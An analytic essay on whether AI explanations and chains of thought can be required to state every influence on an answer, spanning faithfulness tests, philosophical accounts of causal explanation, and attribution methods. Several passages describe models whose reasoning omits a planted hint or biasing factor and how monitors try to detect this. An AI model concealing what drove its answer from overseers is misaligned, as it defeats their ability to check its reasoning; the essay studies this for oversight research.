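# Can an AI explanation be required to state every influence on its answer?

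## What it would mean to state every influence on an AI's answer

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Many current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. A model can also explain its answer afterwards. People read both kinds of explanation to find out why a model answered as it did, so researchers have tried to measure their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they represent what produced the answer. The best-known tests look for omissions. A researcher changes something in the question, sees the answer change, and counts the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention what was changed. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that discussions of such results tend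 to assume that an explanation should mention any information that influenced the answer.

An office dispute shows how many influences that assumption could cover. Martin presents a sales forecast to the board without mentioning that his colleague Asha built most of it. Their manager gives a model a one-page description and asks whether Martin wrongly took credit for Asha's work, with "yes" and "no" as the options. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict each time. In this invented example, it answers "yes" in 80% of runs. Each of the following changes to the prompt, made alone, shifts that figure. Adding a last slide on which Martin thanks Asha lowers it to 20%. Replacing "presented" with "passed off" raises it to 90%. Listing "no" before "yes" lowers it to 76%, and giving Martin a name more common in another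 ethnic group raises it to 83%. Deleting a comma moves it by a hundredth of a percentage point. The training data also matters, since the model might have answered "no" nearly every time if it had been trained on other workplace disputes. Although these figures are invented, experiments have found real effects from the order of options and from a person's ethnicity.

Each of these changes is an intervention, a controlled change to the input or the network made to see how it affects the output. An influence, or factor, is anything whose change would alter the probabilities of the possible answers, and its effect size is how much those probabilities would shift. To verbalize an influence is to state in the explanation that it affected the answer. A chain of thought that only refers to Martin by name, even twenty times, has not verbalized the influence of his name.

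### What the advocates ask for

The most developed version of the demand comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper of 2025 that they revised in 2026. The 2025 version sets three conditions. The reasoning must be procedurally sound, which means that it follows the standards of the field, such as logic or law. It must be causally relevant: if you can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step did no work. And it must be complete, in that it discloses "all the relevant causal aspects" of the conclusion. In the 2026 revision Barez and colleagues split off a fourth condition, causal dependence, to rule out reasoning that is correct in itself but has nothing to do with why the model reached its verdict. (They also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can really reason badly, and then call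 all four conditions jointly necessary.)

The completeness requirement changed between the versions. Both warn against reading it too strictly, but a later passage of the 2025 text says that faithfulness requires a model to verbalize all relevant internal computation steps. The revision says that a chain of thought "need not verbalise every internal computation" but should include all causally important factors. Its standard is a causal abstraction, a simpler causal model whose parts respond to interventions the way the corresponding parts of the network do. Neither version specifies how large a factor's effect must be for the factor to count as relevant or important.

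Divyansh Singhvi's *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning* (2026), another LessWrong post, comes closer to requiring every influence to be stated. It requires faithful reasoning to represent exactly the internal computations that causally influenced the model's output, whether or not they were important, in terms the reader can understand. By contrast, one of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the model not to leave out anything "causally important" for its final answer.

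The argument for requiring every influence to be stated comes from oversight. A developer, or a second model that acts as a monitor, reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble, and can't find them there if the chain leaves out the one influence that matters. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical recommendation that rests on a spurious correlation while the stated reasoning cites something respectable. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam and then writes out working without mentioning the note. In Martin's case, the manager might get three sensible paragraphs about professional norms that never mention the effect of his name.

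Singhvi adds that omissions are worse than additions, because an explanation that includes irrelevant factors still contains the true one, while an omission removes it. This seems right as long as the monitor can pick out the true factor. But if the account of Martin's verdict lists four thousand factors in no particular order, with his name at number 2,713, the manager is hardly better off than if his name were missing. Singhvi concedes part of this, noting that when a monitor compares two models with the same true motive, the one that also lists irrelevant factors may look less harmful.

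A chain of thought that omits an influence can also still contain evidence of it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a detector that read chains of thought and caught about 99% of the cases in which a model had used a planted clue, with false alarms on about 4% of honest attempts. It did nearly as well on simple clues, which the models often failed to mention. But the models could not solve these maths problems without the clue, so a right answer without real working probably stood out. In the informal tests behind *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a hint biased the reasoning only slightly at each step, and even frontier models often agreed with the flawed argument. The three points from Martin's name look much more like this second situation, where omissions remain a concern.

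### Four readings and four complaints

"Every influence" could mean at least four things:

- Every internal computation. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion multiplications per token, so a chain of thought of 500 tokens takes about seven trillion.
- Every feature of the input with a non-zero effect, down to single words and commas. This covers the wording, the order of the options and the name, but not the training, which is no part of the input.
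- Every human-level concept with a non-zero effect, such as Martin's seniority, his apparent intent or the tone of the description.
- Every influence above some size, say five percentage points.

People who object to the demand tend to conflate four complaints. The first is that it is incoherent, so no text could satisfy it even in principle. The second is that it is impossible in practice, because such a text could exist but nobody could produce it. The third is that the text would be uninformative even if somebody could produce it, and the fourth is that pushing models towards it would be undesirable. These complaints do not apply equally to every reading of the demand.

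If stating every influence means listing every internal computation, the requirement is coherent, and an outsider with the model's weights could meet it by rerunning the network and logging each operation. But the log would be uninformative, because it would not show which operations mattered and nobody could read it. Singhvi makes both points in defending a definition that might look like a request for such a log, and Barez and colleagues say outright that they are not asking for one. This reading therefore has few defenders, and an argument against it alone refutes very little.

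The word "non-zero" is a problem for input features because almost any comma has some effect, rounding aside. Attention, the mechanism by which a standard language model draws on earlier text, normally gives every earlier token a weight above zero. Such small effects are hard to establish. When a model reasons before it answers, a researcher has to estimate the rate of "yes" by running the model repeatedly. Reliably detecting the three-point effect of Martin's name (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power) takes about 2,600 runs with each name. Detecting the comma's effect of a hundredth of a point would take about 250 million runs with the comma and as many without, and that is for one comma on one page, so the complaint "impossible in practice" is fair here. Also on LessWrong, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes the same complaint in more everyday terms, arguing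 that a nontrivial decision can depend on so many factors that writing them all down would take an enormous number of words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also think it is unreasonable to expect an explanation in ordinary language to capture every influential factor.

Concepts are fewer than details such as commas, and closer to what an overseer cares about, but there is no fixed list of them. For example, "Martin looked nervous" could count as a separate factor or as part of "Martin seemed guilty". Until someone decides how to count concepts, there is no fact about whether an explanation has covered them all. The demand is therefore unfinished, which is a mild form of the charge that it is incoherent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues something similar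 about faithfulness in general. It shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and it traces such disagreements to choices that the general requirement leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Someone can make and defend those choices for a particular use, but a requirement to "state every concept" does not specify them.

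Setting a minimum size for the influences that must be stated avoids most of this. The list becomes finite and short, and a researcher can check it with a few thousand runs per factor. But a small influence can still be important. With a minimum of five percentage points, the thank-you slide and the phrase "passed off" stay on the list, but Martin's name, which has an effect of three points, drops off. Over a thousand cases like his, that effect means about thirty more people found at fault because of a name, which is exactly the kind of influence the safety argument was about. Lowering the minimum to three points brings the name back, but it also adds the order of the options, which probably interests very few people.

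The complaint that the demand is undesirable works differently, because it concerns what happens when developers act on the demand. Zaman and Srivastava worry that if tests reward mentioning a planted hint, developers will train models to mention hints, and the rest of the explanation may get no more accurate. Another objection is that we do not hold people to this standard. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks why we should expect from a model what we do not expect from a human being who explains a decision. Barez and colleagues have three replies. In critical fields we can check people's accounts against documents and licences. People do not normally undergo training that separates their thoughts from their words, as models may. And researchers may inspect a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), where law and morality forbid arbitrary inspection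 of a person's mind. I find→ 

these replies persuasive as reasons to check a model's account more strictly than a person's. They do not support listing more than the causally important factors, and Barez and colleagues do not claim that they do.

### The regress argument

In its strict form, the charge of incoherence is that no text could satisfy the demand. The best argument for this seems to have no published source, so the reasoning here is original. Each sentence in a chain of thought influences the answer, so a complete chain would have to state the influence of its own sentences. But the sentence that does so is another influence, which needs another sentence, and so on without end.

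A model's written reasoning can itself influence its answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The experiments in *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* show this effect. The experimenters gave DeepSeek R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from there, 100 times for each number of sentences copied. In the post's illustration, the model gives the wrong answer in 10% of runs with nothing copied and in 30% with eight sentences copied. Copying more sentences generally raised the rate further.

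The regress arises only if stating every influence means saying, for each one, that it had an effect. The sentences of a chain of thought are already on the page, so a reader can see them without a further sentence saying that they had an effect. METR's "relaxed faithfulness" reflects this, since a chain satisfies it by either containing every major step of the reasoning or acknowledging the clue. Barez and colleagues also require the steps to have an effect, but they don't require the model to say so.

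Even then, one sentence can cover itself and all the others: "Every sentence here, including this one, affected the verdict." That sentence is finite and may well be true, but it doesn't give the size of each effect. Suppose the demand includes sizes, and the chain contains the sentence "This sentence raises the chance of 'yes' by two points." If the real effect stays between 1.5 and 2.5 points whichever number the model writes, "two" is correct to the nearest point and the regress stops. If the effect changes a lot with the number, there may be no number that makes the sentence true. Something similar could happen with Martin's name. A model that writes "his name is pushing me towards 'yes'" may then correct for it, which would make the sentence false because the model wrote it. So a complete chain with sizes may or may not exist, and to find one the model would have to predict its own reactions.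 That is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't prove that the demand is incoherent.

The regress argument does succeed against one reading of the requirement, that the chain of thought must list every internal computation. Each token the model adds to the list requires some 14 billion more multiplications, which must also be listed, so the list can never be complete. An explanation written after the answer avoids this problem because it cannot influence an answer the model has already given. It can therefore cover the whole chain of thought without having to cover itself.

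A minimum size can also stop the regress, provided that each report has a smaller effect than whatever it reports. If a sentence moves the verdict by ten points and each further report has half the effect of the one before, the seventh report moves it by less than a tenth of a point. But the effects may not shrink, as the case of the name shows. Small effects can also add up, as they did with the copied sentences. Twenty sentences that each raise the chance of "yes" by one point would all fall below a five-point minimum, but together they could move the verdict by twenty.

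## The causes of a car crash: philosophers on complete explanation

Philosophers were arguing about complete explanations long before language models existed. Their usual examples are fires and car crashes, which are simpler than a chain of thought in one respect, because a report on a crash is not one of the crash's causes and so the regress does not arise. But every event still has far more causes than anyone could list.

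### Lewis's crash

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash in which the road was icy, a tire was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was approaching. Lewis counts all five as causes because the crash depended on each of them, meaning that without it the crash would not have happened or would have been much less probable. These causes had causes of their own. The driver's recklessness, which began in his childhood, was a cause of both the drinking and the bald tire, so the chains of causes branch and rejoin when traced back. They include events that hardly anyone would mention, such as the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis calls the whole structure the causal history of the crash, which contains the crash itself and everything it depended on, directly or through intermediate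 steps.

A longer list of the crash's causes can go back as far as possible and still omit links between them. The blind corner and the approaching car caused a swerve. The swerve, the ice and the bald tire caused a skid, and the skid and the drink caused the driver to brake, which made things worse. All this happened in about a second, but the process was continuous, so there were further stages between the swerve and the skid. Lewis therefore calls causal chains dense, though he allows that they may not be if time comes in discrete steps.

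There is also no single right way to divide a causal history into causes. The tire's baldness can be counted as one cause or as two, since its inner and outer halves are both bald. Drunkenness is a collection of impairments, several of which may have contributed to the crash in different ways. The crash therefore has no settled number of causes, just as a model's verdict has no settled number of concepts behind it.

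Lewis concludes that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Naming a cause is one way to do this. Ruling one out is another, so "Nobody had tampered with the brakes" is useful information about how the crash came about. If one witness says that the tire was the cause, another blames the driver's drinking and a third blames the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks that all three can be right about the history. They disagree only about which part of it matters most for some purpose, such as assigning blame or preventing the next crash.

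### From Mill's total cause to Railton's ideal text

John Stuart Mill had come to a similar view in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843. Mill called all the conditions an event needs, positive and negative, its total cause. The negative conditions are absences, such as the lack of grit on the road. In practice people pick one or two conditions and call them the cause, which philosophers now call causal selection. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015) quotes Mill's verdict that this selection is "capricious". Mill says people leave conditions out mostly because listeners will take them for granted, and not on "any scientific ground".

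Lewis points out that an event has many total causes, so there is no single total cause for a complete explanation to state. If the five conditions together were enough to produce the crash, then so was the state of the car and the road half a second later, in the middle of the skid. Each is a total cause at its own moment, and neither includes the other.

Carl Hempel, whose covering-law account was the standard theory of explanation for decades, defined completeness in terms of logic. On his account, an explanation is an argument whose premises state laws and particular facts and whose conclusion is that the event occurred. Peter Railton, in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, illustrates this with a copper wire. Someone heated the wire, and the resistance of copper wire always increases with temperature, so the resistance of this wire increased. For Hempel, an explanation is complete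 if its premises account for everything in the description of the event, and partial if they account for only some of it. If the premises imply that the car would skid out of its lane, but not that it would hit the other car, they explain the collision only partially. Hempel accepted that nobody can explain every aspect of a concrete event, down to the pattern of the broken glass, because it has endlessly many aspects. On his account, an explanation can therefore be complete only relative to a particular description of the event.

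Hempel's definition makes completeness finite, but an explanation that meets it can leave out most of the causes. An argument that cites the ice, the tire, the drink, the corner and the other car need not mention the driver's upbringing. A complete explanation in this sense can also include things that were not causes. Lewis borrows an example from Wesley Salmon in which a man takes birth control pills. Nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that the man does not, but the pills are not the reason.

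Few people could meet Hempel's standard. Lewis asks readers to pick an event they think they understand and write out the full argument, using laws they are confident are exactly right. Hempel had compared a causal statement that leaves the laws and conditions vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Until you find the treasure, you have only the note. Lewis replies that the treasure is scattered over the sea bed after a shipwreck. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth something and may suggest where to look for others. If explaining an event required the full argument, our ancestors, who seldom got the laws quite right, would have explained almost nothing, although they knew a lot about what caused what.

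Railton kept Hempel's arguments but no longer required anyone to state them in full. In his view, each event has an "ideal text", an enormous collection of covering-law arguments in which the conclusion of one is a premise of the next. Lewis describes this view and traces it partly to Railton's *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981). For the crash, one argument might run from the weather to the ice, another from the drinking to the driver's slow reactions, and later ones from the ice and the slow reactions to the collision. Someone who explains the crash conveys part of what is in this text. Lewis thinks Railton's view differs little from his own, except that Railton's vast structure consists of arguments instead of events.

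### Can a text that nobody could write be a standard?

Lewis says that the whole truth about an event's causal history might have no finite expression in any language. That truth can still be a coherent standard. Nobody can write out all the digits of pi, but those digits determine that 3.14 is correct to two decimal places and that 3.15 is wrong. Similarly, the causal history of the crash determines whether the driver's drinking contributed to it, and whether it did so by slowing his reactions. The standard doesn't require a single way to divide up the causes, since the truth about the tire includes the truth about both its halves.

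The ideal text works much less well as a measure of how much an explanation leaves out. The digits of pi come in an order in which the early ones matter most, but causes have no such order. If the causal history is infinite, a one-line police report and a 900-page inquiry both cover a vanishingly small share of it. If it is finite, the share still depends on whether the tire counts as one cause or two. Sometimes one explanation contains everything in another and adds something true, but in most pairs each covers something the other omits, such as the tire in one and the drink in the other. A more complete explanation is not always better either, since adding the birth of the driver's grandmother would not improve the police report.

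Lewis says that more correct information is better, other things being equal, but he also lists several ways a true explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may repeat what the listener already knows, concern the wrong part of the history, or be too jumbled for the listener to find the useful part. He adds that the same would apply to information about Melbourne's rail and tram network. A tourist's tram map should show the lines the tourist needs and no lines that don't exist, but it can leave out the bolts in the track.

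A complete text is therefore a coherent standard for whether an explanation is true, but not for whether it includes enough. With a full record of what influenced the model's verdict on Martin, we could refute a claim that his thank-you slide made no difference, but we couldn't determine whether the model was wrong to leave out the order of the options. Lewis thinks the line between enough and not enough is fuzzy, and that people can show what they want to know, for instance by asking why one thing happened rather than another. Several later philosophers have looked for a firmer rule.

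### Strevens: remove what the crash did not need

Michael Strevens proposed a procedure in *Depth* (2008) for finding which causal influences made a difference to an event. As Franklin-Hall summarises it, the procedure starts with a detailed model of all the causal influences on the event. It then makes the model as abstract as possible, provided that one can still derive from it, in causal order, that the event occurred. Whatever is left in the model made a difference to the event.

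The full model of Lewis's crash would be very large. Gravity weakens with distance but never falls to zero, so, as Franklin-Hall notes, almost everything in an event's past had some influence on it. Even the moon pulled on the car. But the crash still follows if we delete the moon's pull from the model, or if we replace the exact thickness of the ice with "enough ice to make a bald tire slip at this speed". It no longer follows if we delete the ice altogether, so the ice stays in the model, described roughly, as do the tire, the drink, the corner and the other car.

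This rule removes tiny influences without setting a minimum size. It removes the moon's pull because the crash follows without it, however strong the pull was. But what the rule removes depends on how precisely we describe the event. To explain a crash that broke a headlight into exactly eleven pieces, we have to keep many more details in the model.

Even for a simple crash the list of causes is long, because it also includes the petrol in the tank and the lack of a barrier at the corner. Strevens therefore adds a framework, a set of facts that the person asking takes for granted. An insurance assessor who takes the ice and the corner for granted will hear about the drink and the tire, while a road engineer who takes drunk drivers and bald tires for granted will hear about the ice and the corner.

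Franklin-Hall objects that the framework now determines which causes we mention, and the theory does not explain why people choose one framework over another. When someone throws a brick through a window, we mention the throw but not the absence of a wall in front of the window, although a wall would have saved it. Nobody seems to have specified a framework here. Strevens could reply that the question implied one. But a defender can say that about any example after seeing which cause people picked, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

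She makes the same complaint about Kenneth Waters, who argues that which cause we select depends on the comparison group. Suppose that both genes and temperature affect a fruit fly's eye colour. If we compare a red-eyed fly with genetically different flies raised at the same temperature, its genes are the cause of its red eyes. If we compare it with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures, temperature is the cause. The fly is the same in both cases, and Waters does not explain why biologists prefer one comparison to the other.

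### Franklin-Hall: more stability for less content

Franklin-Hall's own rule, causal economy, is that the best explanation has the highest ratio of added stability to information. Stability means that the event would still have happened if other things had been different. The amount of information is measured by the number of ways the world might be that the explanation rules out.

To measure the added stability, we imagine many worlds that differ from ours by small physical changes at some earlier time. We let each world run forward and count how many contain the event. Then we do this again, but put the cause we want to cite back wherever it has disappeared. The increase in the count is the stability the cause adds.

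A cause that would have been present anyway adds very little to an explanation, so we explain a forest fire by a dropped cigarette and not by oxygen. But in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, its presence is unusual and belongs in the explanation of a fire. Franklin-Hall uses the same reasoning to explain why biologists attribute a turtle's sex to the temperature of its egg and a mammal's sex to its chromosomes, although genes and environment matter in both animals.

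The rule might apply to Lewis's crash as follows, using invented numbers. In this example, 1,000 worlds branch off from ours early that evening, all with the ice, the bald tire and the blind corner. The driver is drunk in half of them, and in a tenth of them, independently, the other car reaches the corner at the fatal moment. If the crash needs all five conditions, it happens in 50 worlds. The following table shows what happens when we restore the unstable causes, with a penalty of one unit for mentioning each.

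| Cause restored | Worlds with a crash | Added stability | Added stability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Other car | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Both | 1,000 | 950 | 475 |

The best explanation mentions the drink and the other car together, with the ice, tire and corner as background conditions. Franklin-Hall reaches a similar conclusion about another crash from the philosophical literature, in which an angry driver speeds down a wet lane and hits a barn. She argues that a complete explanation has to cite the unstable factors together, though a policeman might blame the speed, a psychologist the anger and an engineer the wet road. She concedes that when people cite only some of the factors, their circumstances and interests determine which ones.

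This concession weakens the rule in exactly the cases where people disagree, but the choice of worlds seems a bigger problem. If the driver is drunk in 600 of the 1,000 worlds instead of 500, the other car alone beats the pair, by 540 to 470. If the worlds branch off a year earlier, the driver will have replaced the tire in many of them, and the tire may become part of the explanation. If they branch off on the evening of the crash, the tire drops out precisely because it has been bald for a year, which a vehicle inspector would find absurd. Franklin-Hall describes the choice of worlds more fully in a separate paper, so she may have an answer, but she takes no stand on whether the set of worlds is objective.

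### Woodward: selection has several purposes

In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, James Woodward draws on psychological experiments to argue that the way people select causes follows regular patterns and often serves a purpose, though not always the same one. When an effect needs two causes together, people tend to select the one that is rare or that breaks a rule. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a staff member and a faculty member both take pens from a secretary's desk, though only staff are allowed to. The secretary then has nothing to write with when an important message comes in, and participants rate the faculty member as more of a cause. When either of two causes would have been enough, people instead select the more common one.

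Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) account for both patterns with a score that combines necessity and sufficiency. For a cause C and an effect E, the score is

P(C absent) × P(no E if we remove C) + P(C present) × P(E if we introduce C).

Suppose the driver in Lewis's crash is drunk on 10% of his trips and has a bald tire on 60% of them, and the other three conditions are in place. A crash requires both. Removing the drink always prevents the crash, and introducing it produces a crash whenever the tire is bald. The score for the drink is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The score for the tire is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the rule selects the drink.

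The score fits many of the experimental results, but that doesn't explain why people would want to track it. One answer is that people select the cause that would be the best target for intervention in future cases. Getting the driver drunk would be a better way to bring about such a crash than wearing down the tire, because the tire is probably bald already. Removing either cause would prevent the crash, so the drink is at least as good a target whether the aim is to cause a crash or prevent one. Woodward adds that other things should matter too, such as how easy a cause is to change. For example, a road authority can straighten a corner more easily than it can keep every driver sober.

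He also considers the psychologist Patricia Cheng's idea that people treat causal selection as a problem of attribution. If either of two diseases could have caused a patient's symptoms, it is sensible to attribute them to the more common one. This does not fit the crash directly, because the crash needed both the drink and the bad tire. But people might instead ask what usually prevents such crashes. The driver is sober on 90% of his trips and has a good tire on only 40%, so the usual answer is sobriety, and people would again select the drink as the cause.

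None of these proposals works in every case. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard, participants watched animations in which two balls sometimes had to get past separate blockers to knock a third ball through a gate. When both balls failed, the score predicted that people would choose the ball that usually failed, but they chose each ball about half the time.

The proposals can also conflict. Suppose a malnourished patient dies of an infection. Malnutrition alone would not have killed her, but malnutrition combined with any of many infections would have. The score selects the particular infection, because it is rarer than malnutrition. But if the aim is to prevent such deaths, improving the patient's nutrition is probably better than trying to prevent every possible infection. Woodward prefers to select malnutrition, even if most people would select the infection, and he suggests that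 the way people select causes may sometimes need reform.

The main objection to Woodward's approach is that it gives no single rule for choosing between these purposes. If we ask for the cause of the crash without saying why we want to know, the approach may not give a single answer. Woodward would probably not see this as a defect, since he thinks different causal judgments answer different questions.

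### How far selection depends on who asks

Something does not become a cause just because people are interested in it. In an example Woodward uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, even if it was unusual or broke a rule. The disagreement is about how to choose among actual causes.

Lewis leaves that choice to the purposes of the inquiry. In an earlier paper, from 1973, he dismissed the principles behind it as "invidious discrimination" and said that he had nothing to say about them. Strevens lets the question fix a framework, and what made a difference is then an objective matter. Franklin-Hall wants the causal structure to determine most of what counts as explanatory, so that oxygen helps to explain the factory fire no matter who asks. Interests matter only when several explanations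 are equally good or when people give partial ones. For Woodward, interests determine the question, and the facts then determine the answer. He sees no threat to objectivity in this, because there can be a correct answer once the goal is clear.

Franklin-Hall would probably say that the insurance assessor and the road engineer are each giving part of one fuller explanation. Woodward could say that each has correctly answered a different question. Woodward's view seems more convincing here, because Franklin-Hall's calculation also depends on when the comparison starts, and a person's purpose could settle that. Someone asking what the driver should have done differently that evening has a reason to start it that evening, while a vehicle inspector has a reason to start it at the last inspection.

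Once the purpose is clear, it also makes sense to ask for a complete answer, meaning one that includes everything that matters for that purpose. A complete report for the vehicle inspector can leave out the driver's grandmother, but it has to mention the tire. The person who asks should set the purpose, because a drunk driver who could choose it would probably focus on the ice instead of the drinking.

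## Complete accounts in numbers: attribution scores and circuit graphs

A neural network allows one kind of complete account, made of numbers that must add up to a fixed total, whereas nobody can write out the whole causal history of a car crash. In a feature attribution, each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, gets a score for its contribution to the output.

### Scores that add up

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the adding-up requirement completeness. To apply it we need a baseline, which is a second input to compare with the actual one, such as a black image for a network that classifies photographs. They argue that people also use a baseline when they assign blame, because they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. If F(x) is the network's output for the actual input and F(x′) its output for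 the baseline, completeness requires that

sum of all the scores = F(x) − F(x′).

The same property is called efficiency in work on cost sharing, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) mentions. There it means that everyone's shares add up to the total cost.

An obvious way to score a feature is by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. But suppose a network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would have been 0 without it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of feature i is

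(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. These scores satisfy completeness for the same reason that a hiker's climbs and descents add up to the difference in height between the start and the finish.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy it too. To compute them, we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and record how much the output changes at each step. We repeat this for every possible order of the features. Each feature's score is its average change across all the orders.

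The invented figures for Martin's case illustrate this. The baseline is the original description, which gets "yes" in 80% of runs. The actual description adds the thank-you slide, says "passed off" instead of "presented" and uses the other name. Made alone, these changes move the figure to 20%, 90% and 83% respectively. Suppose the slide and "passed off" together give 50%, so the phrase adds 30 points when the slide is there and 10 when it isn't. The name adds three points in every case, so all three changes together give 53%, 27 points below the baseline.

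Three features can be added in six orders. The slide lowers the figure by 60 points in the three orders where it comes before the phrase and by 40 in the three where it comes after, so its score is the average, −50. The phrase adds 10 points in three orders and 30 in the other three, so its score is +20. The name scores +3. The scores total −27, as completeness requires, because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the actual description.

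The next table keeps the model and the actual description the same, and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | "Yes" at the baseline | Slide | "Passed off" | Name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slide, "presented", original name | 80% | −50 | +20 | +3 | −27 |
| Slide, "presented", original name | 20% | 0 | +30 | +3 | +33 |
| No slide, "passed off", original name | 90% | −40 | 0 | +3 | −37 |

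With the second baseline, the slide scores zero because both descriptions contain it. The total also becomes positive, so the scores now explain why "yes" is likely instead of why it is unlikely. All three rows are complete and none is wrong. Choosing a baseline is like choosing the foil in a question about why one thing happened rather than another.

Text often has no natural baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding vector, which replaces the numbers that represent a word with zeros. This is convenient, but no real description of Martin is represented by all zeros. Another option is to subtract the average output over many baseline inputs, but someone has to choose those inputs.

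Even with the same baseline, two complete methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because they average over both orders of changing the inputs, and the output rises only at the second change. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the earlier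 paper's uniqueness claims. They single out the method using other sets of axioms, so a unique answer requires more than completeness.

### Questions that complete scores can't answer

People who use these scores usually want to know what would happen if something changed. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete scores can be useless for such questions. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

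A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender's model looks only at income, gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, and gives the baseline applicants 50% on average. Completeness forces income's score to be +10 percentage points. But the chance of approval could be rising, falling or flat around the applicant's income, because we can always adjust the model at other incomes to keep the average at 50%. The score is the same in each case, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a raise would help. For models with many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one feature near the applicant, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case.

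Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores alone whether more income helps. By the theorem, if the rule gives "yes" at least 70% of the time for every model in which more income helps, it also gives "yes" at least 70% of the time for some model in which more income doesn't help. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would do just as well.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the actual input, with some of the baseline lying outside that range, and that the class of possible models includes simple functions made of straight pieces. The second assumption holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, for which the scores do give the right answer.

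Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem extends beyond the worst case to networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution scores could be used to determine whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether small changes to it matter. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The networks were small by current standards, and none was a language model.

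Martin's three features have only two values each, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the scores can still mislead. In the first row of the table, the slide scores −50, yet removing it from the actual description would raise the figure by 40 points, from 53% to 93%. A feature can even score zero when it matters in every version of the description. If the name adds three points when the slide is absent and subtracts three when it is present, its Shapley value is zero. The scores still add up, so the account is complete even though it gives the name no weight.

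Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. They recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a specific question about a few features but not for a general search.

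Feature rankings may face a further problem when features carry nearly the same information, as income and tax paid do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint that includes a computer-checked proof, claims in its subtitle that no feature ranking is faithful, stable, and complete under such collinearity. This result is about rankings, so it is separate from the limit on complete and linear scores.

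### Tracing the computation inside the network

Attribution scores relate a network's inputs to its output without showing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for following those steps. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the network's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process information at each position in the text. The replacement has millions of units, called features, but at most a few hundred are active on any token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym.

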